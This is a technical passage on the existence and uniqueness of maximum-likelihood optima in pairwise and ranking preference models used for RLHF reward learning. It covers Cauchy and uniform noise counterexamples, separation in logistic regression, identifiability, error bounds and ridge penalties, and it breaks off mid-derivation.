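Azari Soufiani and colleagues list four examples of noise to which their results apply: normal, Gumbel, Laplace and Cauchy. The last is a mistake. The Cauchy density is $1/(\pi(1+x^2))$, and the second derivative of its logarithm is

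$$\frac{2(x^2-1)}{(1+x^2)^2},$$

which is positive whenever $|x| > 1$. The density is therefore log-concave only near its centre. (The Cauchy distribution also has no mean, while the paper assumes noise with mean zero.)

The mistake matters because Cauchy noise can produce two separate optima. Suppose A beat C in 99 of 100 comparisons, A and B each won one of their two comparisons, and so did B and C. These data satisfy Ford's condition, and under Bradley-Terry the only optimum has B halfway between A and C. With standard Cauchy noise, the probability that A beats B at a gap of $d$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan(d/2)$, and the likelihood has two equally high maxima. Both put A about 32 points above C, but B is about 0.15 points below A in one and about 0.15 points above C in the other.

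The heavy tails of Cauchy noise cause this. Under Bradley-Terry, once the gap is large, each extra point by which a loser outscores a winner lowers the log-likelihood by about one unit. Under Cauchy noise, the log-likelihood falls only with the logarithm of the gap, so one enormous upset lowers it less than two large ones do. We can therefore raise the likelihood by placing B next to A, which makes their even record unsurprising, and treating B's loss to C as a fluke, or by doing the opposite.

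Gradient ascent that starts from equal scores stops at a saddle point rather than at either maximum, because symmetry keeps B exactly halfway. The log-likelihood there is −12.28, compared with −11.23 at the two maxima, and moving B in either direction improves the fit.

### Concave and bounded does not mean unique

Concavity alone does not guarantee a maximum, as the example of ten wins out of ten showed. Azari Soufiani and colleagues therefore state in Theorem 2 that, with one score fixed at zero, the set of maximising scores is bounded if and only if Ford's condition holds.

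The "if" half is correct. The argument that bounded the Bradley-Terry scores also works for other noise models. It bounds every set of scores that fits at least as well as equal scores, so a maximum must exist. Because the argument does not use log-concavity, it also guarantees maxima in the Cauchy example.

The "only if" half fails for the most common noise models. Normal and Gumbel noise have full support, meaning they can take any value. If some group of responses is always ranked above the rest, raising that group's scores therefore always improves the fit, so no maximum exists. The proof concludes that the set of maxima is unbounded, but the set is empty, and an empty set is bounded. For noise with a limited range, the proof's conclusion can be right. If the noise is uniform on $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ and A wins ten comparisons out of ten, every gap of 1 or more gives those results probability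 1, so the set of maxima is unbounded. In both cases, the set of maxima is non-empty and bounded if and only if Ford's condition holds.

Even then there may be many maxima. A concave function can have a flat top, and the uniform distribution supplies an example, because its density is constant on its range and therefore log-concave, though not strictly. If $d$ is the gap by which the first response leads, it beats the second with probability

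$$F(d) = 1 - \tfrac12(1-d)^2 \;\; \text{for } 0 \le d \le 1, \qquad F(d) = 1 \;\; \text{for } d \ge 1.$$

A record of 49 wins in 50 comparisons has its best fit at $F(d) = 0.98$, or $d = 0.8$.

In this example, six responses form two chains of three. In the first chain, A beat M in 49 of 50 comparisons, and M beat B in 49 of 50. In the second, D beat N and N beat C by the same margins. The usual loser won the remaining comparison in each pair. Two single comparisons join the chains, with A beating C and D beating B. Ford's condition holds because a sequence of wins leads from every response to every other: A beat C, C beat N, N beat D, D beat B, B beat M, and M beat A.

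The four long records are best fitted by gaps of 0.8, which put A 1.6 above B and D 1.6 above C. Let $g$ be A's score minus D's. Then A is $1.6 + g$ above C, and D is $1.6 - g$ above B. Both of these gaps are at least 1 whenever

$$-0.6 \le g \le 0.6,$$

and both single results then have probability 1. Every term of the log-likelihood is at its own maximum for all these values of $g$, and the total is −19.61 throughout. The data are strongly connected, the log-likelihood is concave and the set of maxima is bounded, yet the data do not determine even whether A is better than D.

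Adding more copies of the same six records would not make the optimum unique, because the two joining results are already certain under the model. A single win by C over A would rule out the whole range, because that result has probability 0 at all of these optima. Under Bradley-Terry, the original six records have one optimum, which by symmetry gives A and D equal scores.

### When all the maxima agree on the order

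Someone who wants only a ranking might not mind several optima, provided they all put the responses in the same order. Theorem 3 of the 2012 paper shows that if no maximising set of scores contains a tie, then all of them give the same strict order. To see why, suppose that one maximum puts A above D and another puts D above A. Somewhere on the line between these maxima, A and D have equal scores. The maxima of a concave function form a convex set, so this point is also a maximum, and it contains a tie.

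In the uniform example, the maximum at $g = 0$ has a tie, and the maxima on either side of it put the tied items in opposite orders. The theorem has limited practical use because checking whether it applies requires knowing the whole set of maxima. It also guarantees too little for RLHF, where the size of each gap affects the trained model.

If only the order of the items matters, one can avoid the likelihood. Alovisetti and colleagues estimate only how often each item ranks above each other item. When the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, the item with the higher score wins more than half the time, whatever that distribution is. Their method requires the noise to be log-concave and its variance to have a known upper limit, but the distribution itself can be unknown. For example, if the variance is at most 1, an item whose score is 0.5 higher than another's ranks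 above it with probability at least 0.60.

### Strict log-concavity restores uniqueness

The flat top appeared because the logarithm of the uniform density has no curvature. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, show that strictly log-concave noise prevents this, at least for likelihoods built from pairs. Their argument assumes that every response's noise density is continuous, positive everywhere and strictly log-concave, and it has three steps.

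1. The difference between two independent noise terms also has a strictly log-concave density. Mathematicians had long known the version without "strictly", but Zhao and Xia could not find the strict version in the literature and proved it themselves.
2. The cumulative distribution function of such a difference is strictly log-concave too, so the log-probability of each observed preference is strictly concave in the gap between the two scores.
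3. As with Bradley-Terry, the log-likelihood is then strictly concave once the shift is fixed, provided that the comparisons link all the responses together.

A finite maximum exists if and only if the data are strongly connected. The printed theorem requires the cumulative distribution functions to be strictly log-concave, but the proof uses the densities. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) gives the same reason for wanting strict concavity, which is that strict concavity and boundedness together guarantee that the estimate converges.

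Strict log-concavity of the noise density is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. The Laplace density is not strictly log-concave, because its logarithm is $-|x|$ plus a constant, which consists of two straight lines. But the difference of two independent standard Laplace terms has density $\tfrac14(1+|x|)e^{-|x|}$, whose logarithm is strictly concave. Pairwise comparisons with Laplace noise therefore have at most one optimum if they link all the responses, even though the theorem does not cover them.

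Normal noise with a fixed variance satisfies Zhao and Xia's condition, so Thurstone's model passes for pairs. Their theorem does not cover the likelihood of full rankings, but for normal noise one can compute its curvature directly. Let every response have noise of variance $s^2$, and move the scores in direction $x$. Differentiating the integral twice gives, for each ranking,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\sum_i x_i U_i \mid \text{ranking}\big) - \operatorname{Var}\big(\sum_i x_i U_i\big)}{s^4}.$$

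The numerator is the change in the variance of a combination of noisy scores once the ranking is known. A ranking confines the noisy scores to a convex region, and restricting a normal distribution to a convex region never increases its variance in any direction. The variance stays the same only in directions in which the region extends infinitely both ways. For a complete ranking, the only such direction is the one that shifts all scores equally. The curvature is therefore negative in every other direction, so the full-ranking Thurstone likelihood has at most one maximum. This argument requires the noise variance to be fixed, and estimating it along with the scores removes the guarantee.

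Azari Soufiani and colleagues find the maximum with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. In each round, it uses the current scores to compute the average value of each noisy score given each reported ranking, then sets each response's new score to the mean of these averages over all the rankings. At the optimum, each response's score equals this mean, which is the normal-noise counterpart of observed wins equalling expected wins. The averages have no formula, so the algorithm estimates them by random sampling. On simulated rankings of five or ten items, three rounds with 4,000 samples were usually enough to recover the correct order. On real ballots, 100 rounds took about 13 seconds per voter on the computers of the time, or an hour for 280 voters.

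### Partial rankings, top choices and ties

The proof of Theorem 1 needs only that a person's report confine the noisy scores to a convex set, and many incomplete reports do this. A voter who ranks only three of fifteen candidates has reported that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the other twelve. These are linear inequalities in the scores, so the log-likelihood remains concave. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, prove that it is also concave when a person places one group above another without ordering the members of either. This is not obvious from the Plackett-Luce formula, which becomes a sum over all possible orders within the groups. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, extend single-peaked likelihoods to some models that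 combine partial rankings with attributes of the people and the alternatives.

Some reports do not qualify. If someone says only that A was not the best of three responses, then B or C beat it, and the noisy scores that fit this report do not form a convex set. Under Plackett-Luce with A's score fixed at 0, the log-probability of the report is −0.41 when B and C both score 0, and −0.12 when one of them scores 2 and the other −2. The point where both score 0 is midway between the two points where they score 2 and −2, but its log-probability is lower, so the log-likelihood is not concave. A negative mark against one response in a set of several is a report of this kind.

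Reporting only the winner keeps the log-likelihood concave but makes a finite optimum harder to obtain. If $N$ people each choose the best of the same $K$ responses, the Plackett-Luce optimum gives each response a winning probability equal to its share of the votes, so a response with no votes has no finite score. With full rankings, a response that nobody puts first can still have a finite score, as long as someone ranks it above another response and the orders are sufficiently mixed. Alovisetti and colleagues find that even when the aim is only to recover the order, the number of winner-only observations needed depends on how rarely the least successful item wins.

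The same reasoning applies to ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, which Hunter includes among his generalisations of Bradley-Terry, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two items is smaller than a threshold. A tie is then a pair of linear inequalities in the noisy scores and the threshold, so the threshold can be estimated together with the scores without losing concavity. Hunter shows that a finite, unique optimum exists if Ford's condition holds and the data contain at least one tie. If there are no ties, the best threshold is zero, which is outside the model's permitted range.

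### Splitting rankings into pairs

Rank-breaking splits each ranking into pairs and replaces the probability of the rankings with a quasi-likelihood. If the noise is strictly log-concave and the retained pairs are strongly connected, the quasi-likelihood still has a unique optimum, but the rewards at that optimum may be wrong.

Suppose that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that A has strength 2 while B and C have strength 1. The true odds of A against B are 2 to 1. With unlimited data, the fitted odds depend on which pairs one keeps:

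| Pairs kept from each ranking | Fitted odds of A against B |
|---|---|
| All three | 2 |
| First place with each of the other two | 2 |
| Second place with third | 2 |
| First with second, and second with third | 1.67 |
| First with third only | 3 |

The last two rows are wrong because keeping only pairs that end up next to each other, or at opposite ends of the ranking, selects comparisons by their outcome. By contrast, each stage of a Plackett-Luce ranking is a choice from a known set, and pairing the chosen response with every remaining response preserves the relative odds.

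Zhao and Xia show that under Plackett-Luce, when every pair of items has the same weight, the estimate approaches the true scores if and only if each position's pairings with all lower positions have equal weight. That weight may differ between positions. Under normal noise with equal variances, only using all pairs with equal weight works. Taking all the pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, therefore works under either model.

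*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that estimates from full rankings, from top places only and from rankings split into pairs all approach the true scores as the number of compared items grows, if the comparisons link the items well enough. The methods differ in precision and in how much computation they need. With three equally good responses and $N$ rankings, the large-sample variance of the estimated gap between two of them is $3.43/N$ for full rankings, $3.56/N$ for all pairs and $6/N$ for winners only. In this case, splitting into pairs loses less than 4% of the precision, while using only the winners loses over 40%.

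However, standard software understates the uncertainty of the split estimate if it treats the three pairs from a ranking as independent. It then reports a variance of $2.67/N$, which makes the standard error 13% too small. This doesn't affect the fitted scores.

For normal noise, using pairs saves a lot of computation, because the probability of a pairwise comparison requires only the function $\Phi$, while that of a full ranking requires a multiple integral. Zhao and Xia simulated rankings of ten items and found their pairwise method faster and more accurate than an earlier one based on matching moments. For Plackett-Luce, they found that a method using the full rankings was the most accurate on large samples but the slowest, while the simplest pairwise method was the fastest but the least accurate.

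### Does normal noise fit real rankings better?

The 2012 evidence that normal noise fits better than Plackett-Luce comes from two collections of rankings. In one, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. In the other, 280 voters ranked some or all of 15 candidates in a public election. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted both models to random samples of 10 or 50 rankings from each collection and compared the fits.

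With samples of 50 rankings, the log-likelihood was higher under normal noise than under Plackett-Luce, by an average of 22.6 for sushi and 44.8 for the election. On 100 test rankings, it was higher by 40.1 and 87.4, so the normal model gave a typical sushi order about 1.5 times the probability that Plackett-Luce gave it, and a typical ballot about 2.4 times. With samples of 10, the results were too variable to show which model fit better.

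In this comparison, Plackett-Luce had one parameter per item, while the normal model also had a variance for each item. The normal model's better fit could come from the shape of the noise, the unequal variances or both, and the experiment does not separate them. Theorems 1 and 2 do not cover a model with fitted variances, as the paper acknowledges, so the better-fitting model has no guarantee of a single optimum and its reported fits may be only local maxima.

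The paper also reports AIC and BIC, which both penalise additional parameters. The published AIC figures imply a penalty for five extra parameters, and the BIC figures imply a penalty for ten. If both used ten, the normal model would still have the better AIC, but its advantage would fall from 35.2 to 25.2 for sushi and from 79.6 to 69.6 for the election. BIC penalises parameters more heavily, and the normal model's BIC advantage for sushi was only 6.1, with a standard deviation of 12.6.

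In another experiment on the same election, Azari Soufiani and colleagues fixed the variances at 1, so the concavity guarantee applied. They fitted the model to random halves of the ballots and compared the resulting order of the candidates with the order from all 280. The Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) averaged a little over 0.4. So on average, leaving out half the ballots reversed the order of about 30% of the pairs of candidates, even though the log-likelihood was concave each time.

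## What changes when the reward depends on features of the response?

Shared features link the scores of different responses, so comparisons on one prompt can help determine the rewards on another. Suppose there are three prompts with two responses each, and people made one comparison per prompt. If every response has its own score, none of the three score differences has a finite best value. Now suppose that only one response in each pair contained a worked example, and that people preferred the response with the example on two prompts and the one without it on the third. If the reward is $\theta$ for a response with an example and 0 for one without, the likelihood has exactly one maximum, at $\theta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

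To get this result, write the reward as $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with $d$ features, and subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one:

$$z_n = \phi(x_n, y_n^+) - \phi(x_n, y_n^-), \qquad \ell(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^N \log \sigma(\theta^\top z_n).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to feature differences without an intercept. In the example, the differences are +1, +1 and −1, so the slope of the log-likelihood is $2 - 3\sigma(\theta)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\theta) = 2/3$. The optimum is finite because some choices raise the estimate of $\theta$ and others lower it. This depends on the assumption that a worked example adds the same amount to the reward on every prompt.

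Free scores are the special case where each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others.

### Two conditions for a unique finite optimum

The first and second derivatives are

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_n \big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_n)\big)\, z_n, \qquad v^\top \nabla^2 \ell\, v = -\sum_n \sigma(\theta^\top z_n)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_n)\big)(v^\top z_n)^2.$$

When the gradient is zero, each feature's total over the preferred responses equals its expected total under the fitted model. If each response has its own free score instead, this condition means that each response's observed wins equal its expected wins.

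The curvature in direction $v$ is zero only if $v^\top z_n = 0$ for every comparison $n$. The log-likelihood is therefore strictly concave exactly when the feature differences $z_n$ span the feature space, meaning that the matrix with rows $z_n$ has rank $d$. This condition depends on which responses people compared, not on which they preferred, because reversing a preference only changes the sign of $z_n$.

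The other condition concerns the choices. If some direction $v$ has $v^\top z_n \ge 0$ for every comparison and $v^\top z_n > 0$ for at least one, then moving the weights along $v$ raises the probability of at least one observed preference and lowers none, so no finite maximum exists.

Together, the two conditions require every non-zero $v$ to contradict at least one observed preference, meaning that $v^\top z_n < 0$ for some $n$. Geometrically, the differences $z_n$ must surround the origin. A. Albert and J. A. Anderson gave the corresponding result for logistic regression in 1984, and statistical software still uses their classification. The SAS documentation page *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* divides all data sets into complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap, and only overlap gives a finite and unique estimate.

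The conditions are also sufficient, for the same reason that Ford's condition bounds free scores. The unit vectors $v$ form a closed and bounded set, so there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every $v$ has $v^\top z_n \le -\delta$ for at least one $n$. Any weights that fit at least as well as zero weights therefore have length at most $N \ln 2/\delta$.

With free scores, the combined condition reduces to Ford's. It also applies to Thurstone comparisons with fixed variances, and to Plackett-Luce rankings if one includes a difference for every pair in each ranking.

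If free scores have a finite optimum, a linear reward has one too. When the comparisons on every prompt are strongly connected, scores that contradict no preference must be equal within each prompt, so a direction $v$ that contradicts no preference must have $v^\top z_n = 0$ for every comparison $n$. If such a nonzero $v$ exists, the likelihood is constant along it, so the optimum is not unique, but a finite optimum still exists.

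### Features that move together and features that never lose

Suppose we add "long" as a second feature, and in all three comparisons above the response with the worked example was also the longer one. The feature differences become (1,1), (1,1) and (−1,−1). Only the sum of the two weights affects the likelihood, so every pair that sums to $\ln 2$ maximizes it. The weights (0.69, 0), (5, −4.31) and (−4.31, 5) all fit equally well, but they give different predictions when a short response with an example is compared with a short response without one. The second pair gives the response with the example a 99% chance of winning, and the third about 1%.

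Adding one more comparison can take the data from infinitely many optima to none. If someone prefers a short response with an example to a short one without, the new difference is (1,0), and the differences now span both dimensions. But the direction (1,−1) contradicts none of the four preferences and agrees with the new one, so the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight goes to infinity and the second to minus infinity. If another person makes the opposite choice, adding (−1,0), the optimum becomes finite and unique, with a weight of zero for the example and $\ln 2$ for length.

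With a single feature, the simplest failure occurs when the preferred response always has the higher value, for example by 0.5, 1 and 2. Every preference then becomes more probable as the weight grows, so no finite weight is best. In a large data set, the failure is more likely to involve one rare feature. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 comparisons are between a response with an insult and one without, and people reject the insult all 50 times. The weight on insults then has no finite best value, however many disagreements the other comparisons contain. The data can't determine how large the penalty for insults should be, even though people may well be right to reject them every time.

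### Testing for separation

With several features a separating direction is hard to spot by eye, but a linear program finds one if it exists:

$$\max_v \sum_n v^\top z_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_n \ge 0 \text{ for all } n, \quad -1 \le v_k \le 1 \text{ for all } k.$$

The zero vector satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is never negative. If the maximum is positive, the solution is a direction in which the likelihood increases forever. If it is zero, a finite optimum exists, and the rank of the differences determines whether that optimum is unique. For four comparisons with differences (1,1), (1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,0), the program returns the direction (1,−1) with a maximum of 1.

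Kjell Konis's thesis *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models* (2007) developed a test of this kind and found it fast enough for routine use. An R function described in *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression* uses the thesis's methods to test the data before fitting and list the weights whose estimates are infinite.

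Without such a test, the output can look like an ordinary estimate. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic/probit regression* shows output from the program SAS for eight completely separated observations. SAS warns that the estimate does not exist but still reports a weight of 4.49 with a standard error of 12.7. The large standard error is a sign of the problem, but developers of reward models rarely compute standard errors.

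Separation is certain if there are no more comparisons than features and the differences are linearly independent, because one can then solve $v^\top z_n = 1$ for all $n$ at once. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the chance for larger samples. If the differences are in general position and people choose by tossing a fair coin, the probability of separation is

$$2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

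which is exactly 1/2 when $N = 2d$. For 4,096 features, a plausible size for the last layer of a language model, it is about 98% with 8,000 comparisons and about 1% with 8,400. People's real choices are partly predictable from the features, which makes separation more likely, so a finite optimum needs more comparisons than this.

### Prompt features and separate scores

A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in $z_n$ and its weight can take any value without changing the likelihood. Changing that weight only shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, which is harmless, but the rank condition fails as long as the feature is included. Products of prompt and response features remain in $z_n$. For instance, a feature that equals the response's length when the prompt asks for a summary, and zero otherwise, lets the reward treat length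 differently for summaries. Prompt features would matter if people compared responses to different prompts. The results in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) also extend to this case.

Some models give each item both a score of its own and a weighted sum of covariates. Fang and colleagues describe one in which the covariates can change from one comparison to the next:

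$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(u_i - u_j + (x_{e,i} - x_{e,j})^\top v\big),$$

where $u_i$ is the item's own score and $x_{e,i}$ holds its covariates in comparison $e$. Home advantage in sport is an example, since a team is at home in some matches and away in others. The log-likelihood is concave in $u$ and $v$ together, and the same two conditions apply to the combined differences, once a constraint fixes the shift of the $u_i$.

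For the optimum to be unique, the covariates have to vary between comparisons of the same items. If $x_i$ is a fixed property of item $i$, adding any vector $w$ to $v$ and subtracting $x_i^\top w$ from each $u_i$ leaves every probability unchanged. The order in which a person sees two responses can vary between comparisons. Suppose that A won nine of ten comparisons with B when people saw A first, and six of ten when they saw it second. A model with an advantage $h$ for the first position then has $u_A - u_B + h = \ln 9$ and $u_A - u_B - h = \ln 1.5$, so A's lead $u_A - u_B$ is 1.30 and $h$ is 0.90. If people had always seen A first, the data would determine only the sum of the two.

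A reward model, as Fang and colleagues point out, is the case without the separate scores $u_i$.

### What comparisons of trajectories leave open

In robotics and games, people often compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. If each step's reward is linear in features, fitting is still logistic regression, on the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals. Any change to the reward function that adds the same amount to the total rewards of both trajectories in each compared pair leaves the likelihood unchanged.

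If people compare only segments of $H$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step adds $Hc$ to the total reward of both segments, so $c$ can't be determined from the data. The constant matters if the trained agent can end an episode early, because a positive $c$ encourages longer episodes and a negative $c$ encourages shorter ones. Comparing segments of different lengths $k$ and $m$ would make it possible to determine $c$, since the constant changes the difference between their total rewards by $c(k-m)$. If the steps are the tokens of a response, $c$ is a bonus or penalty for length.

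Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what would remain unknown about the reward with unlimited data. They assume Bradley-Terry choices and discount later steps, multiplying a reward $t$ steps into a trajectory by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. If people compare fragments of every length, including empty ones, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, because the log-odds that a person prefers a single step to an empty fragment equal that step's reward times a known factor.

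Complete trajectories that begin in a starting state and continue for ever reveal less. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory these changes cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start. If $\Phi$ has the same value in all starting states, every trajectory's total changes by the same amount, so no comparison changes. Setting $\Phi$ to a constant $k$ everywhere adds $(\gamma-1)k$ to each step, which is the undetected constant again. (Skalse and colleagues require $\Phi$ to be zero in terminal states, so $k$ must be 0 if episodes can end.) The comparisons also don't constrain the reward on steps that no trajectory can reach.

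These changes, known as potential shaping, do not alter which policies are optimal, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent acts in the environment where people made the comparisons. It can do harm in a different environment, where previously unreachable steps may be reachable. Skalse and colleagues leave trajectories of limited length to future work. For segments of exactly $H$ steps, shaping adds $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$, so comparing segments that start in the same state and end in different states reveals differences in $\Phi$ between the end states, but the comparisons still cannot identify a constant added to the reward at every step.

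They also find that noisy comparisons determine the reward more fully than noise-free ones, which reveal only how the responses rank. The separation condition leads to the same result. If a person always prefers the response with the higher true reward, the true weights are consistent with every preference, so there is no finite unique estimate, however much data one collects.

### Convergence in the gaps that people compared

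A unique estimate can still be far from the true weights $\theta^*$. Zhu and colleagues bound the error, assuming that the true reward is linear in known features. They maximise the likelihood only over weights of length at most $B$, so a maximum always exists. If the data are separated, the estimate lies on the edge of the permitted region, so its length is set by the choice of $B$.

They measure the error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ with a matrix built from the comparisons:

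$$\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_n z_n z_n^\top, \qquad \|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 = \Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta = \frac1N\sum_n(\Delta^\top z_n)^2.$$

This is the average squared error in the reward gaps between responses that people compared. If the differences span the feature space, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 N}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}},$$

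where $C$ is a constant and $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. (The lemma is printed with $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof gives $2LB$.) If they do not span it, the bound needs an extra term, which one can make shrink at the same rate.

The proof first shows that the curvature of the average log-likelihood along any direction is at least $\kappa$ times that direction's squared length under $\Sigma$. The gradient at the true weights is small because it is an average of independent errors with mean zero. With this much curvature, a small gradient at the true weights means that the maximum is nearby. The rate is useful, but the constant can be very large, since $1/\kappa$ is about 9.5 when $LB = 1$ and about 22,000 when $LB = 5$.

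Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, to make them identifiable. This works for free scores, which the data determine up to a common shift, but not for features in general. In the example of length and worked examples, the data determine only the sum of the weights, and its best value is $\ln 2$, not zero.

A small error under $\Sigma$ does not mean that every weight is accurate. For a new pair of responses with feature difference $z$, the error in the gap satisfies

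$$|\Delta^\top z| \le \|\Delta\|_\Sigma\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},$$

and the second factor is large if people made few comparisons in the direction of $z$.

### What this does to a policy trained on the reward

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the error under $\Sigma$ goes to zero but the policy never becomes good. It has one prompt and four responses. Each response has two features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1, and a third that is omitted here because it is zero for all four responses.

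| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B $N-1$ times, which determines the second weight ever more precisely. They compare B with C only once, and that single result is all there is on the first weight. B wins it with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. If this happens, the fitted first weight is positive, so A scores above D and B scores above C. A policy that picks the highest fitted reward then chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 for every $N$. (The theorem claims only 0.1.)

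In these cases, under their limits on the weights, the fitted first weight is about 1.36 for large $N$, an error of 2.36. Without the limits, it would be infinite. The error under $\Sigma$ still shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, because only one comparison in $N$ involves the first weight.

Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps the same reward estimate but chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward after subtracting a multiple of that estimate's uncertainty under $\Sigma$. The rewards of A and B, measured against C, carry a large penalty. D's penalty is small even though nobody compared D with anything, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B. The loss then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the ordinary policy failed to improve and the pessimistic one approached the optimum.

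The result concerns a policy that takes the highest-scoring response, whereas RLHF penalises departures from a starting model. Zhu and colleagues regard that penalty as a rough form of pessimism. It is very rough here, because with $\beta = 0.1$ a fitted gap of 1.36 still multiplies the odds of B against C by about 800,000, and the size of the penalty does not depend on which differences people compared. Better data would address the cause, and the same analysis suggests asking people next about the pair with the largest $z^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number. In this example, that would mean collecting more comparisons between responses that differ in the first feature.

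### Later bounds

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra term and gives explicit constants if the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is positive. For linear rewards this is a modest gain, since the earlier bound also needs no extra term under that condition. A positive smallest eigenvalue does not guarantee that the weights themselves converge. In the example of four responses, the smallest eigenvalue for the two features in the table is $1/N$, which shrinks at the same rate as the squared error bound.

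A larger improvement comes from assuming that most features do not matter. For both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone comparisons, the best guaranteed squared error under $\Sigma$ is of order $d/N$. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that this falls to order $(k/N)\log(d/k)$ if only $k$ of the $d$ true weights are non-zero. With 4,096 features of which 20 matter, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 106, so the number of comparisons needed falls by a factor of nearly 40, ignoring constants. The estimator that achieves this rate has to try every set of $k$ features, which is infeasible at this size, but a penalised version comes close under further conditions.

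Sparsity also weakens the rank condition. Yao and colleagues require only that the differences in any $k$ to $2k$ features be linearly independent, not that the differences span the whole feature space. Two different weight vectors that each have $k$ non-zero entries differ in at most $2k$ places, so under this assumption they must give different reward gaps for at least one compared pair. The assumption still rules out features that always vary together. In the example of length and worked examples, the weights $(\ln 2, 0)$ and $(0, \ln 2)$ each have a single non-zero entry, yet they fit the original three comparisons equally well.

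## Can a penalty or prior make the optimum unique?

Yes, subtracting a positive multiple of the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood gives it exactly one maximum, at finite scores, regardless of which items people compared or preferred. But where the data alone would leave the gap between two scores infinite or undetermined, the penalty determines its size. For example, if A beat B in their only comparison, one penalty puts A 2.13 points ahead, while a penalty ten times weaker puts it 3.91 points ahead.

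### One finite maximum for any data

With a penalty of strength $\lambda > 0$, known as a ridge penalty, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(r) = \ell(r) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2.$$

For free Bradley-Terry scores, the curvature in direction $x$ becomes

$$-\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2 - \lambda \sum_i x_i^2,$$

which is negative in every direction, including the one that shifts all the scores equally. So $J$ is strictly concave and has at most one maximum. To see that it has one, note that $J = -N\ln 2$ when all $N$ comparisons are between responses with zero scores. Since $\ell$ is never positive, any scores that do at least as well satisfy $\sum_i r_i^2 \le 2N\ln 2/\lambda$, which confines the search to a bounded region. Ford's condition plays no part in this argument.

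The penalty also fixes the shift. Each comparison contributes equal and opposite amounts to the partial derivatives of $\ell$ for the winner's and loser's scores, so these derivatives sum to zero across all responses. At the maximum, the partial derivatives of $J$ are all zero, so $\lambda\sum_i r_i = 0$. The same holds within every group of responses linked by comparisons. The penalty therefore makes each group's scores average zero, and gives a response that nobody compared with anything a score of exactly zero, even though the data don't support these placements.

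The argument requires only that the log-likelihood be concave and never positive, so it also applies to Plackett-Luce, Thurstone with fixed variances, and linear rewards with a penalty on the weights. In the earlier uniform-noise example, where the data did not determine whether A was better than D, the penalty leaves one optimum, with A and D tied. In the Cauchy example, the penalty guarantees a finite maximum, but both original peaks remain if the penalty is weak enough.

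A Gaussian prior has the same effect. If each score has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the log posterior density is $J$ plus a constant, with $\lambda = 1/s^2$. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.01 correspond to prior standard deviations of about 3.2 and 10. A flat prior doesn't help. Whelan (2017) points out in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* that the posterior mode is then just the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that the posterior is a proper probability distribution only under Ford's condition.

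### The size of the gap comes from the penalty

When A has beaten B once, the penalised scores are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, and the best gap solves

$$1 - \sigma(d) = \frac{\lambda d}{2}.$$

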